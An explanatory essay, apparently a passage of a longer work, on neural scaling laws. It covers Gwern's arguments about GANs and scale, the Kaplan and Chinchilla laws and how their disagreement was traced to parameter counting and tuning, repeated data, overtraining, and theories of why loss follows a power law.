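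Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist and early advocate of scaling, attributes the success of GANs to compute. In an online debate, he argued that similar ideas had appeared decades before 2014 and led to little, which is hard to explain if the idea was what mattered, and that the great successes came with large computers. BigGAN, which astonished researchers in 2018 with detailed pictures of a thousand kinds of object, trained on hundreds of Google's AI processors. StyleGAN, known for realistic faces, seemed to need less compute, but its developers had needed hundreds or thousands of full training runs to perfect it.

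Gwern explains the decline of GANs in *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned*. After 2020 the field moved to diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in many small steps. Researchers commonly explained the move by saying that GANs scale worse and are unstable to train. Gwern found almost no evidence that they scale worse. Nobody had published a scaling law for any GAN, and the scaling laws for the alternatives covered an obsolete diffusion model and tiny images.

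Gwern considers the claim that GANs are unstable out of date. Papers in 2022 still supported it with results from small, old networks. BigGAN became more stable when its developers moved from about a million images to 300 million, with no retuning. He and a group of volunteers saw the same thing when they trained a BigGAN on about 110 million mixed images, although a bug kept the pictures poor and they stopped long before training was complete. He concludes that the few people able to scale GANs happened to move on to other work, and that fields go through "fashion cycles".

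Researchers did have one good reason to switch from GANs to diffusion models. In 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol at OpenAI reported that a diffusion model had beaten BigGAN on FID, and Gwern grants that diffusion models made better images at the time he wrote. But a comparison of two finished systems does not show which type would improve faster with more compute.

GigaGAN, a 2023 system with about a billion parameters, was trained on billions of captioned images. It could draw a picture from a text description in 0.13 seconds, because a GAN needs only one pass through the network. On a standard test, its FID, a score for image quality, was slightly better than that of Stable Diffusion, a popular diffusion model. This result refutes the claim that GANs could not scale to such data and bears out a prediction Gwern had made in the debate.

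GigaGAN does not support everything Gwern says about stability. Its developers first tried simply enlarging StyleGAN, but training became unstable, so they had to design a new architecture. *StudioGAN* (2022), a library that reproduces 30 GANs, found StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 harder to train than BigGAN on varied images. Gwern himself had noticed that StyleGAN did badly on such data. Scale made one design more stable, but others needed new ideas before they could be scaled up. GigaGAN's developers also conceded that its pictures did not yet match those of the leading commercial systems.

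R3GAN, from 2024, addresses stability at a smaller scale. Its developers derived a training formula with a mathematical guarantee of local convergence, meaning that training settles once it is close enough to a solution. This let them drop most of the tricks that StyleGAN2 relied on and use a more modern network. The resulting model beat StyleGAN2 on several datasets and compared well with diffusion models, though on small images. These results weaken the claim that instability is inherent in GANs, but cannot show how GANs would perform with a thousand times the compute.

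Gwern is therefore right that the field gave up on GANs without showing that they could not scale. We still don't know whether they scale as well as diffusion models. To find out, researchers would need a loss or FID curve for each, measured over the same range of compute, and neither project produced one.

Capsule networks, which Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton brought to wide attention in 2017, fell from favour as evidence against them grew. A capsule is a group of artificial neurons that represents a part of an object together with its position and angle, and a procedure called routing decides which parts belong to the same object. Capsule networks did very well on handwritten digits. But on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, seven of them combined got 10.6% of the images wrong, while ordinary networks had been getting less than 7% wrong since 2015.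 In 2019 Inyoung Paik and colleagues tested five routing procedures and found that they often did worse than connecting the parts uniformly or at random.

Capsules also ran slowly on hardware and software built for ordinary networks, so large tests were expensive and nobody established how capsules would scale. Still, researchers who dropped them could cite poor results at the sizes they had tried. GANs, by contrast, had been among the best image generators, and their largest runs had gone well.

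### Cleverness hidden in the curve

Gwern concluded from studies like these that architecture matters little, and that the gains researchers attribute to better designs disappear when someone controls for compute, data and parameters. A computer scientist who debated him replied that such a control cannot settle the question. Performance may follow a smooth curve only because many people keep finding clever changes to architectures and training settings. If so, the curve already includes the effect of those changes, and holding compute constant does not remove it.

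The details of the fair comparisons support this reply. Unlike the LSTMs people trained in 1997, the one that won in 2017 used shared word representations and modern dropout, and it lost most of its advantage without either. The metric-learning formula of 2006 was likewise tested with a modern image network. In each case, the old method benefited from a decade or more of other people's inventions, but every competitor had them too, so their effect cancelled out. The studies are therefore good evidence that swapping one component for another added little, but they cannot show that the shared inventions added little.

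Narang and colleagues list residual connections, Adam and the transformer among the advances behind deep learning's success. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. This lets information pass through many layers without being lost, which makes very deep networks trainable. The fair comparisons themselves relied on some of these advances. Melis and colleagues trained their networks with Adam and included a form of residual connection, and Lucic and colleagues trained their GANs with Adam.

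The transformer's advantage also held up in a direct comparison. Kaplan and colleagues tested it against LSTMs with the same number of parameters. The LSTMs did about as well on the first tokens of a passage but worse on later ones, because they made less use of distant context. To measure the combined value of all such inventions, researchers have to train a complete old recipe and a complete new one with equal compute, which is the idea behind estimates of algorithmic progress.

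## Scaling laws for language models, 2020–2024

Kaplan and colleagues ran the first large study of how transformers scale, and their recommendations shaped the most expensive training runs of the next two years. Their smallest model had 768 parameters and their largest had about two million times as many. Their largest dataset was about a thousand times the size of their smallest. The text came from web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts.

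To find out what each resource contributes, they made one scarce at a time. For parameters, they trained models of many sizes on the whole dataset until they had almost stopped improving. For data, they trained one large model on smaller and smaller subsets, ending each run when the loss on held-out text stopped falling. For compute, they found the model with the lowest loss at each budget. Each experiment gave a power law:

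| Scarce resource | Loss | Effect of doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 5% lower loss |
| Tokens (D) | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 6% lower loss |
| Compute (C, in FLOP) | (2.7 × 10^28 / C)^0.050 | 3% lower loss |

The trend also held for other text, such as books and Wikipedia articles, where the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount.

These exponents seem to favour data over size, yet Kaplan and colleagues recommended the opposite. Their advice on spending compute came from another formula, for models that stop training early:

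loss = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

S is the number of training steps, or updates to the parameters, corrected for how much text the model reads between updates. Taking ten times as many steps cuts the second term by 83%, so that term soon becomes too small to matter. The first term falls by only 16% when the model has ten times as many parameters, so reducing it further keeps taking more compute. The way to reach a given loss with the least compute is therefore to train a large model briefly and stop while its loss is still about 10% above where it would settle. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that this takes 65% less compute than training a smaller model almost to completion.

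"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27, where C is the compute used for training. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. The paper suggested that "big models may be more important than big data".

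"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) also noted that its laws could not all hold forever. Because training data would grow so slowly with compute, the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. The paper estimated that the two predictions would cross near 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and expected the laws to fail at or before that point. It described the crossing as many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3 used about a third of that compute the same year.

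### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) says that the 2020 law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. OpenAI followed the law in favoring a larger model over more training data, but made GPT-3 smaller than the law prescribed. Taken literally, the law called for 300 to 500 billion parameters at GPT-3's compute budget, depending on the correction for batch size (the amount of text per update).

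GPT-3's loss matched the forecast curve well beyond the range of the original measurements. Gwern had expected the curve to bend by about 100 billion parameters. In his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he used the result to argue for the old and unpopular idea that simple neural units and learning algorithms produce intelligence when they get enough varied experience at a large enough scale. On this view, a big enough model develops by itself the abilities that seem to need complicated architectures. His main evidence was that GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to do so. GPT-2 had much the same design but mostly could not do this.

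Gwern also suggested a mechanism in which a large network contains a huge number of partial solutions that compete to predict the text. Memorising a few sums is simpler than learning to add, so small models trained on little data memorise. But web text contains far too many sums to memorise, and after enough of them the simplest solution that still predicts well is a procedure for addition. A model trained on many such procedures may then learn the more general skill of working out a procedure from examples. The model, the data and the compute must all be large, because a shortage of any one leads the model to learn shortcuts instead.

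The hypothesis goes much further than the scaling laws. GPT-3 was strong evidence that loss would keep falling as forecast, and some evidence that new abilities would come with it. It did not show that scale alone was enough for general intelligence, and Gwern's mechanism was a conjecture. His conclusion that models with trillions of parameters would be possible and useful to build followed from the 2020 law, which turned out to be wrong about model size.

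### Chinchilla

Several companies soon built models larger than GPT-3 but still trained them on roughly 300 billion tokens. MT-NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, used 2.7 times GPT-3's compute. Even under the 2020 law, a model trained with that much compute should have had about 30% more data than GPT-3, but MT-NLG had 10% less. Microsoft and Nvidia had evidence for making the model larger, but keeping the amount of data about the same looks more like imitation of GPT-3.

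Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested the balance between size and data again at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Then they estimated the best allocation in three ways:

- They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time, then found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute budgets. The best size grew as C^0.50.
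- They fixed nine budgets and trained models of different sizes at each. A larger model had to read less text to stay within the budget. Loss plotted against size formed a valley, and they fitted a parabola to find its lowest point. The best size grew as C^0.49.
- They fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs and calculated the best allocation from it. The best size grew as C^0.46.

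All three exponents are far below 0.73. They imply that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, and the first two methods put the best ratio at around 20 tokens per parameter. The large models of the time were nowhere near it:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
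| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

DeepMind trained Chinchilla to test the prediction. It used about as much compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The formula from the third method shows why this should help:

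L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

It is the sum that Rosenfeld's team had used in 2019. E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite training. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For the two models, they give:

Gopher: 1.690 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99

Chinchilla: 1.690 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

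Gopher's main problem was too little training data, which added almost five times as much to its loss as its limited size did. Chinchilla was a smaller model trained on more data, so its limited size added slightly more to its loss, but its limited data added much less.

Chinchilla was better than Gopher on nearly everything DeepMind measured, and it took much less computing power to run. On MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, its average score was 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. It did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1% against 54.4%.

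The comparison was not perfectly fair, because DeepMind had also changed the optimizer from Adam to AdamW, kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training and slightly altered the tokenizer. In a trial with 680 million parameters, the new optimizer and extra precision clearly lowered the loss by themselves. Hoffmann and colleagues made a cleaner comparison at 10^21 FLOP. They trained a model with 4.7 billion parameters, the optimal size under the 2020 law, and one with 2.8 billion, the optimal size under their own law, and the smaller model performed better.

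Chinchilla supports both sides of the wider argument about scale. It confirmed that a curve fitted to small models can guide a very large training run. But most of its advantage over Gopher came from using the same compute more effectively, which counts as an improvement in method.

Chinchilla also changed Gwern's expectations. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he predicted that Google's PaLM would remain the largest dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token. DeepMind estimated that a trillion-parameter model would be the best use of training compute only with 21 trillion tokens and 221 times Gopher's compute. Gwern still held the scaling hypothesis, which treats data as part of scale.

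### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind attributed the difference between their results and OpenAI's to the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, which helps the loss settle. OpenAI's schedule stretched over about 130 billion tokens whatever the budget, so the learning rate had barely fallen when a run was measured after 10 billion tokens. This made short runs on small amounts of data look worse than they were. DeepMind showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but did not show that it changes the best model size.

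Porian and colleagues tested this by recreating OpenAI's set-up and correcting one thing at a time, in more than 900 training runs. The table gives the exponent for the best model size after each change, on one of their two datasets:

| Set-up | Best size grows as |
|---|---|
| Like OpenAI's | C^0.84 |
| Also counting the last layer | C^0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | C^0.60 |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to each run | C^0.57 |
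| Tuning the optimizer for each size, without decay | C^0.50 |

The first row is above 0.73 because OpenAI had reached that figure by correcting for batch size. Its uncorrected exponent was 0.88.

The last layer of a language model turns the network's internal numbers into a score for each token in the vocabulary. OpenAI left out both this layer and the embeddings, which turn input tokens into numbers, when counting parameters and compute. The omission makes little difference for a large model, but it excludes about 90% of the computation in the smallest models that Porian and colleagues trained.

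During warm-up, at the start of training, the learning rate rises from zero. OpenAI's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the best total training length for some small models. OpenAI's batches were also too large for small models, which received only a few hundred updates in an efficient run. Learning-rate decay, the explanation DeepMind had suspected, lowered the loss but had little effect on the exponent.

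Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found the same main cause almost entirely by calculation. They estimated that a model with N parameters outside its embeddings has about 47,500 × N^(1/3) more in its embeddings. If N grows a thousandfold, from a million to a billion, the total grows only about 180-fold, from 5.7 million to 1.05 billion. Counting only N therefore makes the best model size seem to grow much faster than it does. When Pearce and Song generated artificial results from DeepMind's formula and analysed them using OpenAI's way of counting parameters and range of model sizes, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

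The advice to favour model size over data came largely from flaws in how OpenAI counted and trained its smallest models. Unequal tuning, which Melis and colleagues had found can make one architecture look better than another, here made it look better to spend compute on larger models than on more data. The error grew with extrapolation, because a small difference in exponent becomes a large difference in model size after a thousandfold increase in compute.

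Pearce and Song also explained that the two studies reported such different returns to compute because OpenAI's exponents describe the whole loss and DeepMind's only the part above the irreducible loss. OpenAI's exponents for compute were 0.057 and, after the batch-size correction, 0.050, while DeepMind's formula implies 0.155 to 0.178, depending on the constants used. When Pearce and Song fitted OpenAI's type of curve to results generated from DeepMind's formula, they got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069.

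The choice of exponent affects how impressive scaling looks. At 0.05, halving the loss takes a million times as much compute, whereas at 0.178, halving the reducible part takes about 50 times as much. Multiplying compute by 70 twice, roughly the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4, would remove 78% of the reducible loss at 0.178, compared with the 35% that an exponent of 0.05 suggests. Ord's description of scaling as poor fits the total loss better than the part that a better model could remove.

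### Repairing the constants

DeepMind's third method had its own problem. Its formula recommended about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's budget, while the other two methods recommended about 20, the ratio that DeepMind actually used. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, investigated at Epoch AI. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they reconstructed 245 of its training runs from a chart, reading each loss from the colour of a dot. They excluded five outliers and fitted the formula again:

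| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Refitted | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.35 | 2,085.4 | 0.37 |

The published constants fitted the reconstructed runs badly for two reasons. DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens and accounts for most of the poor fit. The program fitting the constants had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. DeepMind's researchers confirmed this.

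One warning sign in the original paper was the narrow range DeepMind gave, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent relating the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

The new constants change the comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla:

| Predicted loss | Published constants | Refitted constants |
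|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.993 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Infinitely large model, 300 billion tokens | 1.941 | 1.949 |

With the refitted constants, Chinchilla's predicted advantage shrinks by about half. These constants also imply that a large enough model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens could have matched Chinchilla, although training it would have taken an enormous amount of compute. Under the published constants, no model trained on that many tokens could have matched it, whatever its size.

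Chinchilla's balance of model size and training data was good because α times the size penalty almost exactly equaled β times the data penalty, which is the condition for the best allocation of compute. With the refitted constants, both products are 0.028 for Chinchilla, while for Gopher they are 0.018 and 0.048. A well-proportioned model could have matched Gopher's predicted loss with about half the compute.

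### How far to trust a fit

Some of the constants are still very uncertain. The refitted B is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293, because a larger B combined with a larger β or E can fit the same runs almost equally well. For an infinitely large model trained on 100 billion tokens, an amount of data within the range of DeepMind's measurements, the published and refitted constants predict similar losses of 2.03 and 2.01. At 10 trillion tokens, which is beyond that range, they predict 1.78 and 1.85.

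The fit also depends on the choice of runs. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, the size and data penalties shrink together, and it is hard to tell from the results how much of the improvement came from each. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted formulas to runs like these and used them to predict the losses of runs with other ratios. DeepMind's formula explained 78% of the variation on average, and OpenAI's only 50%. Part of the problem was again the fitting program, which in 183 of 900 fits of OpenAI's formula left both scale constants at their starting values and adjusted only the exponents.

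Even DeepMind's valley method can put the lowest point in the wrong place. It fits a parabola, which is symmetrical, but when α and β differ, one side of the valley is steeper than the other. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites a paper by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases of this kind.

Readers often cannot check for such errors. Li and colleagues surveyed more than 50 scaling studies and found that 45 described their trend with a power law, and that most left out details needed to reproduce the result. They proposed a checklist for future studies.

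DeepMind's practical advice has held up better than the constants in its fitted formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice still held after deliberate changes to the method. One reason is that, for a given amount of compute, loss changes little near the best model size. By the refitted formula, halving Chinchilla's size and doubling its data would have raised its loss by only about 0.005. A developer can therefore misjudge the best size by a factor of two with little effect on loss, but misjudging the exponent and extrapolating a long way can raise the loss substantially.

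The best ratio is not always 20 tokens per parameter, however. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute budgets, which would favour more tokens per parameter. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found that better data favours fewer tokens per parameter.

### When the text runs out

Training data is a much scarcer resource under DeepMind's Chinchilla law than under the 2020 law. When compute grows a hundredfold, the Chinchilla law calls for about ten times as many tokens, while the 2020 law called for 3.5 times as many. A developer who runs out of new text can train on the old text again, but the Chinchilla law covers only runs in which nearly all the text is new.

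Muennighoff and colleagues extended it to repeated text in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They assumed that each further pass through the data teaches the model less than the one before, and replaced the number of tokens with an effective number:

effective tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of times the model repeats them after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If R* is 15, for example, four passes over the text are worth as much as 3.7 times that amount of new text, and 16 passes are worth as much as 10.5 times. However long training continues, the total can never exceed 1 + R* times the unique text, which is 16 times in this example.

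Each pass over a fixed stock of text uses the same compute, so the loss stops following a power law in compute and levels off above the irreducible loss. Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating text was still worthwhile, contrary to earlier advice, and that adding computer code could extend the supply of text by a further factor of two.

How much a model can gain from repeated data also depends on the method. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) used the same formula to compare ordinary language models with diffusion models, which learn to restore corrupted text instead of predicting one token after another. The diffusion models gained more from repetition. A method that does worse when text is plentiful may therefore do better when it is scarce, which is a reason not to dismiss it as a fashion after one comparison.

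### Why developers train past the optimum

Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. This ratio does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards, which grows with the number of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had already noted that a model smaller than the optimal size is useful when that cost is included. A developer who expects heavy use therefore has a reason to train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. In a note added to his 2022 essay, Gwern describes a massive shift towards small models.

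According to the refitted formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half of Chinchilla's size, would need about 3.7 trillion training tokens to reach the same loss. Training it would take 30% more compute, but running it would take half as much per token. Since running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, the smaller model would use less compute overall after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use.

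The data and compute required rise quickly as the model shrinks further. A model a quarter of Chinchilla's size would need about 29 trillion tokens and five times the training compute to match Chinchilla's loss, and one with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not reach that loss with any amount of data. These figures assume that the formula holds at far more tokens per parameter than DeepMind tested.

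Overtraining also complicates comparisons between released models. An overtrained model has a higher loss than the best model that could have been trained with the same compute. Someone who plots loss against training compute for such models may conclude that scaling has slowed, when developers have chosen to use more compute in training so that the models need less to run.

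## Why loss follows a power law

A fitted curve gives no reason to expect that loss will keep falling at the same rate beyond the largest training run. A theory that explains the exponent could give a reason and show whether a better architecture would change the slope. Several theories produce power laws, but they explain the exponent differently.

### Approximating a smooth function

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, began with the textbook problem of approximating a smooth function of d numbers, each between 0 and 1. The possible inputs fill a d-dimensional cube. One way to approximate the function is to divide this cube into small cubes with sides of length s and fit a simple formula inside each. There are s^(−d) small cubes, so the number of parameters, N, grows in proportion to s^(−d).

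A constant formula has an error proportional to s, so its squared error is proportional to s^2, or N^(−2/d). A linear formula has an error proportional to s^2, so its squared error is proportional to s^4, or N^(−4/d). Many neural networks compute functions made of linear pieces, so Sharma and Kaplan predicted an exponent of 4/d. Cross-entropy gives the same exponent because it increases in proportion to the square of small errors in the predicted probabilities.

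In d dimensions, halving s cuts the loss 16-fold but requires 2^d times as many parameters. That is 16 times as many in 4 dimensions and about 9 × 10^15 times as many in 53.

Sharma and Kaplan assumed that a network maps its inputs onto a surface, called the data manifold, that keeps only what matters for the task. The number of dimensions of this surface, d, is much smaller than the number of raw inputs, which for a photograph is thousands of pixel values. They estimated d from the distances between data points inside the trained network. As d rises, fewer points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as the nearest. The share is a quarter in two dimensions and about one in a thousand in ten.

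The prediction was close for small networks trained to imitate other networks with 2 to 19 inputs, and for a simple image classifier. It was much less precise for language. The exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured for parameters implies 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan estimated at least 90 in a small version of GPT-2. The theory allows this difference because it treats 4/d as a minimum, which a network can exceed if the function has a simple structure. But 90 dimensions would allow any exponent above 0.044, and the method of estimating d is unreliable above about 20. The theory therefore explains why the exponent for language is small, but does not predict its value.

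It also explains why the line stays straight for so long. When d is large, even a slight gain in resolution takes many more parameters, so the power law can hold across many orders of magnitude. But Sharma and Kaplan noted that the manifold might be thin in some directions, like a pancake, so that only very large models could resolve those directions. The slope would then become shallower, and a curve fitted to smaller models would not predict the change.

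*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to data. The typical distance from a new example to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the exponent for data should also be inversely proportional to d. They found that when a small model trains on more and more data, its loss instead approaches the model's own floor with an exponent of 1, whatever the architecture or dataset, because the remaining error comes from random variation in the training sample. An unusually steep curve may therefore mean that the model is too small.

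To find out what controls the exponent, Bahri and colleagues altered standard image datasets. Merging 100 categories into broader ones had no visible effect on the exponent, while adding random noise to the images changed it a lot. The exponent seemed to depend more on the images than on the categories the network had to sort them into. Widening the network also raised the exponent, up to a point.

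### Learning skills in order of frequency

Text seems less like one smooth function than a huge collection of separate facts and skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, supposed that a model either has a given skill or lacks it, and learns the most frequently useful skills first. In the simplest version, predicting each token takes one skill. Rank the skills by how often they are needed, and suppose that the frequency of the skill with rank k is

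p(k) = k^(−(α+1)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1. Let the average loss be b on tokens whose skill the model lacks, and a on the others. A model with the n most common skills then has an expected loss of

L(n) = a + (b − a) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

For large n, the sum in brackets is close to the area under the frequency curve from n to infinity, which is n^(−α) / (αZ). This gives

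L(n) ≈ a + (b − a) / (αZ) × n^(−α)

so the reducible loss is a power law in the number of skills. If α is 1, for example, a model with the 10 most common skills still lacks the skill for 5.8% of tokens, and one with the 100 most common lacks it for 0.6%.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the exponent for parameters is α. For data, Michaud and colleagues assumed that a model needs a minimum number of examples, τ, to learn a skill. It learns every skill up to the rank n at which D × p(n) = τ, so n grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 1, the hundredth skill occurs 1/100 as often as the tenth. Learning ten times as many skills therefore takes 100 times as much data, and the exponent for data is 0.5.

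A test of the idea used 500 artificial puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. Each puzzle asked whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a 100-digit binary string was odd or even. Small networks learned each puzzle abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly because they learned different puzzles at different scales. When α was low, as it is for language models, the curves of loss against amount of data departed substantially from the predicted slope.

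The evidence from language models was weaker. Across the six smallest models in the open Pythia family, loss fell as a power of parameter count with an exponent of 0.083, which implies that skill frequencies fall with a slope of 1.083. To look for the skills, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and grouped those that would change its parameters in similar ways during training. In one group, the tokens continued a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell with a slope of 1.24, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with any exponent from 0.04 to 0.44. On the puzzles, where the true slope was 1.4, the same method gave about 1.1.

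Michaud and colleagues' model also predicts how the two exponents are related. If the exponent for parameters is 0.34, as DeepMind published, the exponent for data should be about 0.25. DeepMind reported 0.28, which Michaud and colleagues noted was slightly closer to their prediction than to the exponent for parameters. But Epoch AI's later refit gave 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, which removes most of this support. OpenAI also found a larger exponent for data than for parameters.

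Michaud and colleagues thought their riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. Loss on most tokens improved gradually across several model sizes, which their theory can explain only if predicting a token usually requires several skills. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives their result as a limiting case of a broader model of how data cluster. In the broader model, a network learns many skills gradually and in parallel. In the original theory, the loss curve can be extrapolated only as far as rarer skills keep following the same frequency law.

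### Predicting the exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted the exponent for data from two measured properties of a text. They reasoned that with more data, a model can learn to use words further back:

1. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β).
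2. In a sample of D tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is proportional to D^(−1/2). A model can detect correlations only out to the distance at which they sink below this noise, which grows as D^(1/(2β)).
3. Uncertainty about the next token falls as the model uses more of the preceding text. With n earlier tokens, the part above the irreducible loss is proportional to n^(−γ).
4. Putting the usable distance from step 2 into step 3 gives a reducible loss proportional to D^(−γ/(2β)).

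They measured β and γ in two collections of text and compared the predicted exponents with the learning curves of models trained on them. The last column gives 95% intervals for a line through the first eight points of each curve:

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.173–0.185 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 0.147–0.161 |

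Cagnetta and colleagues did not adjust any constant in the prediction to match the learning curves, which makes this a much stricter test than earlier theories had passed on language. However, they estimated γ from the losses of trained models because counting every long sequence of words is impractical, so the prediction does not come entirely from the text. Several architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ does describe the text.

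The test was narrow. TinyStories contains short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText contains Wikipedia articles. Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on both datasets but Llama-style models only on TinyStories. The usable distance reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas leading models can take in more than 100,000 tokens and train on trillions. In WikiText, the correlations had a different slope beyond about 32 tokens, so the formula might give a different exponent for a larger training set. The estimate of γ for WikiText used only three points.

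The formula also assumes that a model learns to make good use of nearby words before more distant ones become useful. If it learns more slowly, with an exponent δ smaller than γ/(2β), the loss falls at that slower rate. Cagnetta and colleagues found that a GPT-2-style model learns fast enough, but they expect shallow networks and methods that count phrases to learn too slowly to reach the rate set by the text.

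Other work suggests that loss can follow a power law even when the data does not contain one. Barkeshli and colleagues found scaling laws in models trained on random walks through networks of points, where the correlations had no power-law structure. When they trained models on progressively simpler imitations of language, the exponents shifted steadily, so the data still affected how quickly loss fell with scale.

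In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu attributes part of the loss to the network's structure. A language model passes lists of numbers between its layers, and the length of these lists is called its width. The model has to represent many more features than its width, so the features overlap and interfere, which adds a loss proportional to 1/width. Adding layers reduces error mainly by averaging. If this is right, a network that stored features differently might have a different slope even when trained on the same text.

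### Whether architecture changes the slope

If the data determines the slope of the loss curve, a new architecture can lower the curve but can't change its slope, so it saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. Researchers who switch between such architectures change the compute they need only by a constant factor, which is small enough that tuning one model better than another can hide a real gain or create a false one.

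Sharma and Kaplan supported this view with experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, in which the losses of LSTMs and transformers differed by a roughly constant factor over a wide range of sizes. Hestness and colleagues found parallel lines for recurrent language models, which also supports it. But LSTMs make less use of distant context, so the reasoning of Cagnetta and colleagues implies that the LSTM curve should flatten once there is enough data to make that context useful. The lines may therefore be parallel only at modest sizes.

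Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, tested the question more directly at Google and DeepMind. They trained over 100 models, with about 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same web text and for the same number of steps. For each architecture they fitted a line to loss against compute. A larger slope means that the loss improved more with compute, and the numbers are comparable only with one another:

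| Architecture | Main change to the transformer | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | 0.54 |
| GLU-Transformer | Gated units inside each layer | 0.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | Layout found by automated search | 0.44 |
| MoS-Transformer | Output blends several sets of probabilities | 0.43 |
| Lightweight convolutions | Attention replaced by combining nearby tokens | 0.32 |
| Performer | Cheaper approximation of attention | 0.25 |
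| ALBERT | Layers share the same parameters | 0.08 |

Attention is the step in which a transformer draws information from other tokens. Designs that changed it drastically scaled worse than the ordinary transformer. When compute roughly tripled from one model size to another, the ordinary transformer's loss fell by 8.4% and the Performer's by 2.7%. The convolutional model's loss started close to the transformer's, at 2.50 against 2.47, but its largest version reached only 1.75 against 1.49. The last tripling of its parameters lowered its loss by just 0.01. Researchers who rejected such designs for use in large language models therefore had evidence and were not merely following fashion.

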